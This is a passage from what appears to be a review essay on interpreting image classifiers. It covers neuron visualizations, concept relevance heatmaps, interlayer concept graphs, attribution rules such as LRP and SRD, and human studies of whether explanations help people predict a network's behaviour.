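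The researchers chose a neuron in the layer just before ResNet-18's linear head and made images for the 25 classes most strongly connected to it by the head's weights. The images for fireboats and suspension bridges showed long diagonal lines, those for manhole covers and saltshakers showed round holes, and those for Maltese dogs and orangutans showed animal faces. For another neuron, the class images showed a response to spiders that the researchers could not recognise in the photographs that activated it most.

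These images make a polysemantic neuron easier to describe, and the class names help readers see which pattern might matter for which prediction. But the additional guidance can also add unrelated content to the image. For example, the prompt "Image of a cornet, horn, trumpet, trump" could produce Donald Trump's face beside the instrument. Rewarding the class score also pulls the image towards typical features of the class. The neuron may not respond to some of these features, so the mask has to remove them.

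In a survey, Ju and colleagues found that people preferred the class images to standard visualizations, but the survey did not test whether people understood the neurons correctly. The images are still made by optimisation, so the network may process them differently from photographs.

### Where a feature fires and what activates it

Reference samples often have a highlight over the place where the unit is most active. In a vision transformer, this can mislead readers, who naturally assume that the highlighted area shows the concept. This type of network divides an image into square patches and computes a vector for each one. In every layer, a step called self-attention mixes information between the patches, so by the later layers, the vector for a patch of floor may contain information about a face on the other side of the image.

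Han, Kim and Kwak (2025), in *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision*, studied this in a CLIP vision transformer, after training an SAE for each layer. To find out what had activated a feature, they applied attribution methods to the feature's activation rather than the network's output. This produces a heatmap that scores every image patch by its contribution to that activation. They call the heatmap the feature's effective receptive field and the overall approach CaFE.

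One feature, which the researchers named "despair", was most active on a patch of background floor. The heatmap attributed this activation to spilled pills elsewhere in the picture. The researchers also write that the feature fires only when spilled pills appear together with a frowning face. A heatmap for one image can't establish this, because it doesn't show what would happen with only the pills or only the face. Another feature might have seemed to detect open mouths, but the heatmaps indicated that it also depended on the eyes and nose of a roaring face.

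To check the heatmaps, Han and colleagues ran an insertion test. They started with a blank image, added patches from the original image in order of importance, and measured how quickly the feature's activation recovered. The activation recovered faster when they ranked patches by the heatmap than by the feature's activation on each patch. The heatmap ranking did better across the network's layers, though only modestly for features that are active in the same place as their concept. AttnLRP, which passes relevance scores backwards through the transformer layer by layer, performed best of the four attribution methods they compared.

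The test is evidence that the heatmaps are a better guide than the location of the activation. It is weaker evidence of what a feature needs in a complete photograph, because the mostly blank test images are unlike the network's training images. Also, a set of patches can be enough to restore an activation even if other sets would work.

To estimate how often the two locations differ, the researchers counted how many of the first 100 features in each layer had most active patches that did not match the heatmap. They found few of these non-local features before layer 9, and all of those belonged to the class token, an extra vector that summarises the whole image and has no position in it. The share peaked at about 14% in layer 22. Many of the non-local features represented abstract or composite concepts, such as "three" or "knight in armour".

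The 14% figure is rough because it rests on subjective judgements of 100 features that Han and colleagues did not select at random. They used the first 100 from Matryoshka SAEs, which tend to learn broader concepts in their earlier features, so these may not be typical of the rest. Even if the figure is accurate, the most active patches were in roughly the right place for 86 of the 100 features in the worst layer, but a reader can't tell from the highlight alone which features are the exceptions.

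### Labelling features by what activated them

*From Local to Global to Mechanistic* (Kim, Han and Kwak, 2026) uses the same kind of heatmap to label features. The patches where feature 14 in layer 22 was most active seemed to be in arbitrary places. But the heatmaps highlighted three round objects in one image, two dogs and a person in another, and the digit 3 on a ball in a third, so the researchers labelled the feature "Three".

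A feature in layer 20 was most active in scenes with knights, so it could have been responding to the knights, their armour or the setting. The heatmaps concentrated on the metallic texture and structure of the armour. Class-token features have no most active patch to show, but the heatmaps for one of them consistently covered green areas, and the researchers called it "Green Image".

These labels are plausible, but Kim and colleagues did not score their accuracy or test whether people could use them to predict when the features would be active. Confirming the label "Three", for example, would require showing that images of two or four things activate the feature less. The quantitative evidence is again an insertion test, in which the heatmaps generally did better than ranking patches by activation. The researchers called their heatmap explanations causal in 2025, but in 2026 they wrote that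 they do not claim formal causal identification for their framework.

Some features remain hard to name even with a heatmap. For the class "grasshopper", Kim and colleagues compared three important SAE features with three concepts they found by clustering a network's vectors. The image regions for the clusters clearly showed parts such as antennae and eyes, while the regions for the SAE features were less consistent. Kim and colleagues present this comparison only as an illustration, and one class is not enough to show which method generally gives clearer concepts.

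Each heatmap takes a forward and a backward pass through the network and explains one feature's activation on one image, so a global label made from these heatmaps summarizes sample-level explanations. The label also still depends on the dataset, because the images are the ones in a particular collection that activate the feature most. The heatmaps don't measure the feature's relevance to the network's output.

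## Experiments that trace one prediction through a model's concepts

Researchers can estimate whether a unit affected a given prediction by starting at the output and working backwards through the network. Achtibat and colleagues do this with Concept Relevance Propagation (CRP), which draws a separate heatmap for each unit and measures how much that unit contributed to the prediction.

### How CRP divides up a prediction

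CRP extends an earlier attribution method, Layer-wise Relevance Propagation (LRP). LRP treats the score of the chosen class as an amount of relevance. It divides this amount among the units of the last hidden layer, then divides each unit's share among the units in the layer below, and continues until it reaches the pixels.

The shares depend on how the network computed the score. Input i adds z_ij = a_i × w_ij to unit j, where a_i is the input's activation and w_ij is the weight of the connection. The contributions of all the inputs add up to z_j. If unit j has relevance R_j, input i receives

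R(i ← j) = (z_ij / z_j) × R_j

An input that supplied a third of the unit's total therefore receives a third of that unit's relevance. If an input feeds several units, its relevance is the sum of what it receives from each. The fractions for each unit add up to 1, so the total relevance stays the same from layer to layer.

Suppose two channels have relevance 3 and 1 for the class "dog", and both take input from two parts of the image, a and b.

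| | Relevance | Input from a, b | Relevance passed to a, b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Channel 1 | 3 | 2, 1 | 2, 1 |
| Channel 2 | 1 | 0.5, 1.5 | 0.25, 0.75 |
| Sum | 4 | | 2.25, 1.75 |

LRP produces only the sum, in which a and b look about equally important. The sum doesn't show that channel 1 relied mostly on a and channel 2 mostly on b.

CRP recovers the separate rows by masking. It sets the relevance of all but the chosen channels to zero before passing relevance down from that layer. Keeping only channel 1 gives the map (2, 1), and keeping only channel 2 gives (0.25, 0.75). LRP already masks the output in this way when it starts from one class and sets the others to zero. CRP can also mask several layers in the same backward pass. Keeping two channels in one layer gives a map that combines them, while keeping one channel in each of two layers gives a map of only the relevance that passed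 through both.

Adding up all the values in a map gives the channel's total contribution, which is 3 or 1 here. The brightest area of a heatmap may not correspond to the channel with the largest total. In a photograph of a dog, fur contributed more than the eyes, but the ordinary heatmap was brightest around the eyes because their relevance was concentrated in a few pixels.

For a photograph of a northern flicker, a type of woodpecker, the ordinary heatmap highlighted the bird's head, especially its black eye and a red stripe. It didn't show whether the colours or the shapes mattered, or how much the head mattered compared with the feathers. CRP attributed the prediction to channels for dots, red spots, black eyes and stripes. The dots, which were mostly on the bird's torso, contributed most. The red-spot channel also responded to some red in the tail feathers.

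The same procedure can trace a channel back to channels in earlier layers. For a photograph of a bee-eater, it traced a channel that Achtibat and colleagues named "animal on branch" to channels for horizontal wood, knobbly brown textures, and colourful feathers and threads. These links are specific to the photograph, because other combinations of earlier channels can activate the same channel.

### Why relevance selects different reference samples

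The names of these channels come from reference samples, which Achtibat and colleagues select by relevance instead of activation, a method they call Relevance Maximization. The two criteria can yield different samples because a unit's effect depends on how later layers use its activation.

Suppose a unit computes x₁ − 2x₂ and outputs zero whenever the result is negative, as units in many networks do. One image gives x₁ = 5 and x₂ = 4, so the result is −3 and the output is zero. Another gives x₁ = 2 and x₂ = 0.5, so the output is 1. Selecting reference samples for x₁ by activation favours the first image, although x₁ had no effect on this unit's output there, while selecting them by relevance favours the second.

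In an intermediate layer of a ResNet, Achtibat and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.11 between the average activation and average relevance of the neurons in one channel. For a single, strongly active neuron, the correlation across images was 0.55. Activation is therefore only a weak guide to relevance.

Channel 350 in one layer of VGG-16, an ImageNet classifier, responds to both cars and coarse patterns. The images that activate it most show brightly coloured vehicles, bananas and artichokes. Its top three classes by relevance are "alligator", "limousine" and "crocodile", and the most relevant images are mostly grey. The network apparently uses the coarse-pattern response mainly for reptile scales. For the most relevant alligator image, the channel ranked second in its layer and accounted for 5.1% of the layer's total relevance, counting positive and negative values alike. For the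 image that activates it most, which shows an ambulance, it ranked 27th and accounted for 0.8%.

In another case, the network's weights provide a check that doesn't depend on LRP. Two filters in the first layer of a bird classifier respond most strongly to green, but the relevance-based samples for one, filter 55, show yellow. Red and green light make yellow, and filter 55's weights allow red and suppress blue, while the other filter's weights suppress red. Filter 55 can therefore detect yellow, even though pure green activates it more.

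Activation-based selection is also more sensitive than relevance-based selection to how researchers combine a channel's values into one score. For a channel that the network uses for sea scenes, ranking images by maximum activation produced mostly furry dog legs, while ranking by summed activation produced sea scenes. For a channel used for bow ties and neckties, the maximum produced ties and the sum produced round orange shapes. Ranking by relevance produced the expected theme for both channels, whether by maximum or sum. In VGG-16 more broadly, the image sets chosen by maximum and summed relevance overlapped more than the two activation-based sets did.

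That stability is useful, but a stable selection could still be wrong. Achtibat and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to measure which selection conveys a concept better, and suggest looking at both. Samples chosen by activation show what a unit can respond to, including responses the network rarely uses. Samples chosen by relevance are closer to the unit's normal use, if the attribution method is right.

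Even well-chosen photographs can mislead a reader when they are shown whole. One channel's samples included a bird with a red spot on its head and a drill giving off blue sparks, but the channel was responding to the stripes on the bird's breast and the hair-like shape of the sparks. Achtibat and colleagues admit in a footnote that the conspicuous details had distracted them too. They reduce the problem by cropping each photograph to the area that can affect the unit and blacking out the parts with low relevance.

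### A filter that detects watermarks and whiskers

Achtibat and colleagues used CRP to examine VGG-16's prediction for a photograph of a safe. The ordinary heatmap highlighted a horizontal band across the middle, where the photograph had a watermark. This suggested that the network was using the watermark, but didn't show what it detected there or whether it did the same in other images.

They ranked the filters of one late layer by their relevance within the band. The top filters included 361, 203 and 483. Reference samples chosen by activation suggested that these filters detect white strokes. For filter 361, those samples included spider webs and whiskers, but the samples chosen by relevance mostly showed written characters. Researchers call a shortcut like relying on written characters a Clever Hans feature, after a horse that appeared to do arithmetic but was reacting to its questioner's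 body language.

To test how much the prediction depended on the watermark, the researchers set the 20 filters with the highest relevance in that region to zero, one after another, and recorded the network's confidence in the four most likely classes. The filters had helped the prediction but weren't decisive for recognising the safe. Achtibat and colleagues conclude that the network works correctly on safes without watermarks. One photograph is weak evidence for this conclusion, and they report another example in which a prediction depended strongly on an artefact.

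They then worked in reverse, looking for the classes in which filter 361 was most relevant. Besides "safe", these included "whistle", "mop", "screw", "mosquito net" and "can opener". Photographs in all of these classes had similar watermarks, some so faint that people could easily miss them when checking the dataset. The CRP heatmaps for the filter concentrated on the watermarks' characters. However, the filter contributed to predictions of pumas through the whiskers, and to predictions of spider webs through the web itself.

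Deleting filter 361 would therefore remove a shortcut for some classes and legitimate evidence for others, so Achtibat and colleagues suggest correcting the problem class by class. The global description "thin white strokes" is accurate, but it does not reveal the problem with safes, and the heatmap for the safe does not reveal the problem with whistles. The researchers found both problems by using one prediction to choose a filter and then looking at that filter's role across the dataset.

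### Filters that respond alike but count differently

A reader might save time by treating several units that respond to the same images as one concept. Achtibat and colleagues looked for groups of such units by comparing where filters were active in each other's reference samples. One group in VGG-16 responded to keyboard keys, round buttons, dials and roof shingles. The researchers examined four filters from this group on photographs of a laptop and a remote control.

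| Filter | What its reference samples show | Relevance for "laptop" | Relevance for "remote control" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 and 94 | Round buttons and dials | Negative | Positive |
| 357 | Typical keyboard layouts | Positive | Negative |
| 446 | A mixture of round and angular keys | Slightly negative or none | Slightly negative or none |

All four filters were active on the buttons in both photographs, in partly the same places. A list of active concepts would have contained "buttons" four times without showing that some filters were evidence for the class and others against it. Filter 446 was active but nearly irrelevant in both photographs, though it matters for another class, "typewriter keyboard".

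Merging the filters would remove a distinction that the network uses. A single importance score for filter 357 would also mislead, because the sign of its contribution depends on the class. A separate global summary for each class could capture this difference if the filter plays the same role in every photograph of that class, but the two photographs shown in detail don't establish that it does. The signs also come from LRP. If they are correct, switching off filter 357 should lower the laptop score and raise the remote-control score.

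### Graphs of concepts across layers

Kim and colleagues, who used heatmaps to label features, also trace predictions through several layers at once. In their interlayer concept graph, each node is a concept, and each edge shows how much a concept in one layer contributed to a concept in a later one.

They treated the activations of all the channels at one position in an image as a vector. For each layer they collected 50,000 of these vectors, one per image, favouring positions that contributed to the output. They grouped the vectors into clusters and used the centre of each cluster, rather than a single channel, as a concept. A new image's vectors can be approximated as weighted sums of a few concepts, and the graph includes the concepts that contributed most to the class score.

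To calculate the edges, Kim and colleagues rebuild an earlier layer's activations from its concepts, then run only the part of the network between that layer and a later one. They measure how closely the result aligns with the direction of a chosen concept in the later layer, and use an attribution method to divide this score among the earlier concepts.

They tested several attribution methods on ResNet50, using 100 images. They removed the earlier concepts in order of their supposed importance and measured how quickly the alignment with the later concept fell. In a second test, they started with no concepts and added them in the same order. Integrated Gradients performed best in both tests. It raises the activations gradually from zero to their actual values and accumulates the effect of each concept along the way. Adding only some of the concepts sometimes gave a higher alignment than adding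 all of them, because the rest counted against the later concept.

When the model correctly classified a photograph of a house finch, a concept for "red" in an early layer strongly influenced the prediction, although most of the picture was grey background. The red concept contributed to "bird chest" in a later layer. Other concepts, such as "round head" and "bird torso", also supported similar classes, and the red plumage distinguished the house finch from those classes.

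In another photograph, the network mistook a tiger cat for a boxer dog. The graph contained two main routes to the output. The lower half of the image activated concepts for striped cat faces and legs, which led to "tiger cat" and "tiger". The upper half activated boxer concepts, which led to "boxer". A standard heatmap for "boxer" could also have highlighted the upper half, but it wouldn't have shown the intermediate concepts or the competing route.

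The third case was a photograph of a border collie that the researchers had altered slightly to make the network classify it as a sea slug. According to the graph, the alteration had redirected a strong "black-white stripe" concept, which normally came from the dog's fur, and added a weak "sea-slug wrinkle" concept. The concepts in earlier layers, such as white fur and a rounded ear, each looked normal. The error arose in how they combined, so a reader who checked them one at a time would have missed it.

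These explanations are plausible, but Kim and colleagues present the two errors as qualitative examples. If the diagnosis of the tiger cat error is right, removing the boxer concepts should restore the correct answer. The insertion and deletion tests support the edges between layers on average, so they provide weaker evidence for any particular route. The researchers list interventions as future work.

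### Searching a network's units by meaning

The search that started from filter 361 required someone to notice the watermark first. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) proposes a way to search a whole network directly. SemanticLens uses a foundation model (a large model trained on broad data) suited to the subject area to represent each neuron as a vector that captures its meaning. The vectors form a database with links to the relevant training data and the network's predictions.

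Someone who had found one neuron for written characters could search such a database for others with similar vectors, without inspecting every neuron's reference samples. Because the vectors share one space, researchers can also use them to compare what different networks have learned, even if their architectures or training differ. The aim is to analyze networks systematically without needing a person at each step.

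This lets an auditor begin with a concept that should not influence a model, find the neurons that represent it, and only then look for predictions that used them. The last step requires the links to predictions. The four keyboard filters, for example, would probably have similar meanings in any such database, and only their relevance would show their opposite roles. The search also depends on how accurately the foundation model interprets the images. A concept that it misinterprets would get a misleading vector, much as CLIP labeled photographs of crops "fairy."

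### How much depends on the attribution rule

Every CRP result depends on the rule for dividing relevance, and the basic rule becomes unstable when contributions nearly cancel. Suppose a channel has relevance 1, and inputs a and b contribute 5 and −4 to it. The contributions total 1, so a and b receive relevance 5 and −4. A modest change in b's contribution, from −4 to −4.9, reduces the total to 0.1, so a's relevance rises tenfold to 50 and b's becomes −49.

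Some variants of LRP avoid this. One ignores negative contributions, so a would receive 1 and b would receive 0 in both cases. Achtibat and colleagues follow recommendations to use different variants in different parts of the network. They also write that the conservation of relevance ensures that a concept's score corresponds to its impact on the prediction. Conservation doesn't ensure this, because both rules in the example above conserve relevance but assign very different scores.

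Kim and colleagues developed another rule, Sharing Ratio Decomposition (SRD), which divides relevance between whole vectors. If an input contributes the vector u to a total vector v, its share is (u · v) / ‖v‖². In the earlier two-channel example, the total vector is (3, 2). Input a contributes (2, 0.5) and input b contributes (1, 1.5), so their shares are 7/13 and 6/13. Of the total relevance of 4, a receives about 2.15 and b about 1.85, compared with 2.25 and 1.75 under LRP. The difference is small here, but SRD's shares don't depend on which channel mattered more to the class.

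To compare the heatmaps that different rules produce, Kim and colleagues set 200 random pixels of an image to zero and measured how much the class score fell. They calculated the correlation between this fall and the total relevance of those pixels, using 752 ImageNet images.

| | VGG16 | ResNet50 |
|---|---|---|
| LRP variant that ignores negative contributions | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| Best version of SRD | 0.21 | 0.14 |

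SRD did better, but even its correlations were low, perhaps partly because removing 200 of about 50,000 pixels barely changes the score, which leaves little change for a heatmap to predict. The test didn't include CRP's mixture of rules, so it is only indirect evidence about CRP.

No rule was best for every purpose. Integrated Gradients did better than LRP at measuring the edges between concepts in ResNet50, whereas AttnLRP, the transformer version of LRP, did best in the earlier insertion tests on SAE features. Heatmaps can also change when the prediction doesn't. Kim and colleagues made imperceptible changes to 100 images that kept VGG16's outputs nearly constant but made the heatmaps more like those of other images. Among the six methods they tested, SRD produced the heatmaps that changed least. It is therefore worth checking a heatmap before relying on it, by removing the parts it highlights,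 as Achtibat and colleagues did with the watermark filters.

### Channels are not always concepts

CRP's masks apply most easily to channels, and Achtibat and colleagues assume for simplicity that each channel encodes one concept. They acknowledge that a set of filters may encode a concept together, and their own cases include exceptions to the assumption. At least six filters responded to the watermark, and channel 350 responded to both cars and reptile scales. Selecting reference samples separately for each class helps with a channel like 350, because a reader can compare its alligator samples with its limousine samples. The researchers still name the concepts based on their subjective reading of the samples.

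When several channels represent a concept, the result depends on how their relevance is combined. Kim and colleagues give an example with two image positions. One has relevance 1 and −1 in two channels, and the other has 0.4 and 0.4. Adding the values makes the second position more relevant (0.8 against 0), but adding their absolute values makes the first more relevant (2 against 0.8). LRP doesn't determine which method is right.

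Clusters avoid the assumption about channels, but they reconstruct the original vectors only approximately. In the eight ResNet50 layers that Kim and colleagues reported, the reconstruction error was 37% to 69% of the original vectors' length. The graph's edges describe what the network does with these reconstructions, so they can miss anything the concepts leave out. SAEs reconstructed the last two layers better, but in the other six their errors were larger than the vectors themselves, which is worse than replacing every vector with zeros. The large errors probably reflect poorly fitted SAEs more than a general weakness of the method.

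In *CFM*, Wittenmayer, Rao and colleagues (2026) do use an SAE, which they train on CLIP's vectors for individual image patches. They first smooth the vectors so that patches with similar content have similar vectors. They name each concept automatically, choosing the name whose CLIP text vector is closest to the concept's direction. A heatmap of the concept's activation shows where the concept occurs in an image, but not which patches caused the activation. Kim and colleagues use their heatmaps to show those causes in vision transformers.

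Wittenmayer and colleagues also arrange the concepts in a hierarchy. A general concept becomes the parent of a more specific one if it is nearly always active in the patches where the specific one is active. "Turtle", for example, could be the parent of "turtle shell". The method compares patches, so "field" doesn't become the parent of "cow" just because cows often stand in fields.

### How many concepts one image involves

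Computing a CRP heatmap for one concept takes about as long as one backward pass, and mapping the most relevant concepts in every part of an image takes seconds. Reading the results takes longer, and the published examples usually show only a few concepts, such as the five channels for the northern flicker.

The alligator photograph illustrates what such a selection omits. The second most relevant of the layer's 512 channels accounted for 5.1% of the layer's total relevance, so the channels ranked second to tenth together accounted for at most 46%. Many of the channels outside the top ten may each contribute almost nothing, but their combined effect isn't necessarily small.

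The interlayer graphs involve even more concepts. Kim and colleagues use eight concepts per channel, or 16,384 in the last block of ResNet50. About 0.6% of the weights at any one position are nonzero, which leaves roughly 105 concepts, and the layer has 49 positions. The graph for the house finch shows the top five concepts in each of six layers, plus a few it shares with other classes. Each concept comes with ten example images, so a reader trying to understand one prediction has to look at 300 images for the top five concepts per layer alone.

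A hierarchy could shorten such a list if readers looked at the general concepts first and opened the specific ones only when necessary. The keyboard filters suggest a limit to this, because a heading such as "buttons" would combine evidence for a laptop with evidence against it. The examples can be reused, though, because someone who has learned what filter 361 responds to only needs its new relevance score and heatmap for the next photograph. Later work extends this by grouping predictions with similar concept relevances into prototypes.

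## Experiments with human readers

An accurate explanation is of little use if readers draw the wrong conclusions from it. *Best of both worlds* (Schrouff, Baur and colleagues, 2021) is the most direct test of whether people can do without local explanations, which cover individual predictions. Participants predicted a classifier's answers with no explanation, a global explanation, or both a global and a local one.

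### One score for images and classes

The explanations use concept directions, as the global score TCAV does. Schrouff and colleagues found that TCAV can rate a concept as important even when the network ignores it. They trained a network to distinguish vertical from horizontal bars in images where colour, red or green, was irrelevant to the answer. The network classified every test image correctly without relying on colour, but TCAV gave colour a statistically significant score in two of the three layers.

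Their alternative, Integrated Conceptual Sensitivity (ICS), compares an image with a baseline, such as a blank white image:

ICS = (change in the amount of the concept) × (average slope of the class probability along the way)

Suppose the amount of "striped" rises from 0 in the baseline to 2 in a photograph, and each unit of "striped" adds 0.3 on average to the probability of "zebra". The ICS is then 0.6. TCAV uses the slope at the photograph itself. The probability may already have levelled off near 1 there, so the slope would be a poor measure of how much the stripes had contributed. In the bar images, the ICS was close to 0 for colour. For orientation, it was about 0.5 for vertical bars and −0.5 for horizontal ones.

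Averaging ICS over many images gives a global score on the same scale as the local scores, so a reader can compare one image with the rest of its class.

### Predicting a classifier's answers about zebras

Seventy-eight machine-learning researchers and practitioners each looked at 40 pictures from the internet, many of them borderline cases, such as a cross between a zebra and a donkey. For each picture, they said whether they would label it "zebra" and whether they expected an ImageNet classifier to do so.

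All participants received background, including training images, three sample predictions and a statement that the classifier recognised 92% of zebra photographs. The global group also saw a chart of the ICS scores across zebra images for six concepts: animal, striped, savannah, four-legged, horse shape and colour. The researchers told this group that the network relied mostly on the presence of an animal and on stripes. The combined group received all of this plus the six scores for the picture in question.

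| Correct predictions of the classifier's answer | No explanation (27 people) | Global (28 people) | Global and local (23 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 40 pictures | 69% | 65% | 82% |
| 19 pictures where the classifier agreed with most people | 66% | 66% | 84% |
| 11 pictures where it disagreed with most people | 68% | 68% | 74% |
| 10 pictures that people labelled inconsistently | 65% | 58% | 72% |

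The global chart did not improve accuracy, which was 69% without explanations and 65% with the chart. This slight drop could be chance, because its p-value of 0.03 is not corrected for the number of comparisons. Adding local scores to the chart raised accuracy to 82%. People who saw both also agreed more with one another about what the classifier would do. Their agreement was 0.60, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.35 without explanations and 0.28 with the global chart alone.

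The breakdown by type of picture is only approximate. Weighting the combined group's three scores by the number of pictures gives 78%, not 82%. The improvement was not statistically significant for the 11 pictures that the classifier got wrong, and errors are often what people most want to explain.

Prior expertise probably doesn't account for the combined group's success. On a scale from 0 to 3, its members rated their experience with interpretability at 1.1 on average, compared with 1.8 in the group without explanations. But no group saw local scores alone, so the study can't show whether the global chart added anything. Some people in the combined group reported that it did, saying they gave more weight to a local score if the concept was important globally.

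The local scores may also have revealed the answer. The researchers calculated them from the classifier's response to the same picture, and told participants that a positive score meant a higher likelihood of "zebra" and a negative score a lower one. One of their formulas shows that in the last layer of a two-class network, with a baseline that makes the network maximally uncertain, ICS equals a non-negative constant times (p − 0.5), where p is the probability of the class. Every nonzero score is then positive if the network predicts the class and negative if it doesn't, whatever the concept. The zebra classifier had 1,000 classes, so the signs were less reliable, but participants could still have used them without understanding what the classifier had detected.

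One remedy is to give people explanations while they learn how a classifier behaves and test them afterwards. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) describes an experiment with 1,150 people that did this. One control group received heatmaps that highlighted whatever was visually conspicuous in each image and had nothing to do with the classifier. This group predicted the classifier's decisions less accurately than people who received no explanation. Uninformative explanations can therefore make people's predictions worse, which makes it more plausible that the global chart of zebra concepts was a slight distraction.

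Schrouff and colleagues acknowledge that their task was inherently local and may have been a poor test of global explanations. A chart of what usually matters for zebras can't show whether the classifier detected stripes in an unusual picture. The chart might have helped more with a question about the classifier's general behavior, such as whether it often relies on a grassy background.

### Detecting the influence of a black border

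Achtibat and colleagues tested whether people could tell from an explanation that a network had relied on an irrelevant feature. They fine-tuned two copies of VGG-16, one of which learned to use a thick black border around the image. Participants saw explanations of predictions for images with this border and judged whether the border had influenced each prediction. They couldn't tell from the image alone, because the border was present whether or not the network used it.

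The participants came from the crowdsourcing platform Amazon Mechanical Turk and didn't need any background in AI. Each of five groups of 25 people saw a different type of explanation. One group saw CRP's heatmaps and reference samples. The other four groups each saw a single heatmap from Integrated Gradients, SHAP, LRP or Grad-CAM, which makes coarse heatmaps from a late layer of the network.

| Explanation | Correct when the border mattered | Correct when it didn't |
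|---|---|---|
| CRP | 89.1% | 72.6% |
| Grad-CAM | 74.9% | 52.6% |
| Integrated Gradients | 53.7% | 49.7% |
| Guessing | 50% | 50% |

People were significantly more accurate with CRP than with any of the other four methods. Grad-CAM came second and Integrated Gradients last. Even with CRP, people thought the border had an influence in 27% of the cases where it had none. With every method, they were better at recognising the border's influence than at ruling it out, perhaps because the question had already drawn their attention to the border.

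People's confidence was a poor guide to their accuracy. The Integrated Gradients group was the most confident, at about 77%, although its answers were barely better than guesses. The CRP group was almost as confident, at about 76%, and was right far more often. Participants rated the detailed heatmaps from Integrated Gradients and LRP as the clearest explanations and CRP as the least clear. Achtibat and colleagues conjecture that the amount of information in CRP may have overwhelmed some people.

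They also point out that participants knew which feature to look for. Confirming a suspicion about a border is easier than discovering a shortcut nobody has mentioned, so the 89.1% accuracy may not carry over to an open-ended search.

The experiment supports CRP over ordinary heatmaps, but it doesn't test whether people need sample-level explanations, since no group saw only a global view. Such a group might have done well, because the correct answer apparently depended on which of the two networks had made the prediction, and a display of the networks' units might have shown that only one of them had learned to use borders. The results also don't distinguish the effect of CRP's reference samples from that of its separate heatmaps.

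The researchers write that they chose groups of 25 so that the differences in accuracy would become significant. Estimating the necessary size in advance is good practice, but adding people until a difference became significant would make the p-values too low. The gap between CRP and the other methods is large enough that adding people this way is unlikely to explain all of it.

### Predicting how a unit responds

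Other experiments have tested global views on their own, by measuring what people can learn about a unit from pictures of what activates it. In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020), participants had to choose which of two photographs activated a unit of GoogLeNet more strongly. Alongside the photographs, they saw reference images, some of which activated the unit very strongly and others very weakly.

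Ten participants chose correctly 82% of the time with synthetic reference images made by feature visualization, 92% with photographs as references, and close to the chance level of 50% without references. When they answered correctly, they were also more confident with photographs and took about 3.7 seconds less. Borowski and colleagues had included photographs only as a baseline for judging the synthetic images.

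A second experiment, with 23 people, varied the number of references:

| References | Synthetic | Photographs |
|---|---|---|
| One strongly activating image | 64% | 73% |
| Nine strongly and nine weakly activating images | 72% | 91% |

A single picture of a unit was only moderately informative. Additional photographs helped people much more than additional synthetic images did, and three participants stressed that the weakly activating images were important to their decisions. Experts in neural networks did no better than other people. Accuracy did not differ significantly between random units and units that looked especially easy to interpret.

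People can recognise a photograph that activates a unit without knowing which part of it matters. If a unit responds to dogs' eyes, someone who thinks it responds to whole dogs will usually still choose the right photograph. In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) devised a task to test whether people know which part matters. They made two copies of a photograph that strongly activated a unit, and covered part of each with a square, placed where it reduced the activation most in one copy and least in the other. Participants had to choose the copy that activated the unit more.

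The researchers assigned 50 crowdworkers to each type of reference image. Without references, people were right 60% of the time, because some squares obviously covered the main object or only empty sky. Synthetic images raised accuracy to 67%, and photographs, a mixture of both, and photographs with all but one patch blurred raised it to 66% to 67%. Two simple rules that ignored the unit did nearly as well, with 63% accuracy. One was to always choose the copy with the main object uncovered, and the other was to always choose the copy whose square hid the less varied area.

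Two of the researchers took the test and did only 1 to 6 percentage points better than the crowdworkers, so carelessness probably doesn't explain the low scores. But the squares had a fixed size and shape, so they often couldn't cover exactly the part that mattered. Accuracy also varied greatly between units and tended to be higher when the two copies differed more in activation.

Photographs lost their advantage over synthetic images in this task. This makes sense if much of their benefit in the earlier experiment came from their overall resemblance to the test photographs. But synthetic images, which are supposed to isolate the cause of an activation, did not do significantly better than the photographs.

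### Moderate activations and newer networks

Both experiments used photographs from the extreme end of a unit's range. In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) tested what happens when the activations are less extreme. They reused the task of choosing between two photographs on 767 units from nine image networks, including vision transformers and networks trained on hundreds of millions of images. More than 1,900 crowdworkers gave over 130,000 responses, of which 76,000 passed all the quality checks.

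With extreme test photographs and real reference images, people answered correctly about 80% of the time for every network. Synthetic reference images helped less for every network. None of the newer networks had units that were easier to understand than GoogLeNet's, and the units in the most recent ones were slightly harder to understand.

For two of the networks, the researchers then replaced the most extreme test photographs with ones from the 99th percentile of the unit's activations, but kept the same reference images. Accuracy fell sharply with real reference images and nearly to chance with synthetic ones. With real references, accuracy fell further at the 95th and 85th percentiles. People didn't necessarily understand the same units well in the harder versions as in the easy one.

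This result complements Geirhos and colleagues' theorem about a unit's extremes by showing that people have trouble with real units too. Zimmermann and colleagues considered whether the moderately activating photographs might belong to a separate kind of response, which would have made the test unfair. The activations tapered off smoothly, with no separate peak. That doesn't entirely rule out a separate kind of response, because a unit could respond strongly to one pattern and moderately to another without producing two peaks.

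Testing people's understanding of every unit would also be expensive. The researchers estimated that testing GoogLeNet's roughly 7,000 units would take more than 200,000 responses and cost about $25,000. They released their data so that others could develop automated measures, but found no simple measure that could replace human responses. Neither how rarely a unit responds nor how concentrated its response is within an image reliably predicted how well people understood it.

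### From a unit to a prediction

Participants in these experiments never had to work out what a network would answer or why. In 2023, Zimmermann and colleagues themselves distinguished their interest in a network's internal processing from methods that explain its decisions to users.

Someone who understands a unit perfectly may know when it will be active but not how this affects the output. For example, they could predict that all the keyboard filters would respond to a laptop without knowing which of them lowered the score for the laptop class.

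Errors also add up when a prediction depends on many units. If a reader judged each unit correctly 92% of the time, as in Borowski and colleagues' best condition, and the errors were independent, the reader would judge all ten of ten units correctly only 43% of the time. Explaining a real prediction would be harder, because the reader would have to estimate each unit's activation on one image instead of choosing between two images at opposite extremes.

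Conversely, a person can predict a network's output without understanding any of its units. Most people would expect an image classifier to label a clear photograph of a zebra correctly, and they'd usually be right. People could therefore score well in Schrouff and colleagues' task without understanding the classifier's reasoning, and those who scored poorly in the unit experiments might still be able to predict a classifier's answers.

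### What more recent studies compare

A full comparison would give different people global explanations, explanations of individual predictions, or summaries of many such explanations, and test everyone on the same questions. A brief search found no study from 2025 or 2026 that does this.

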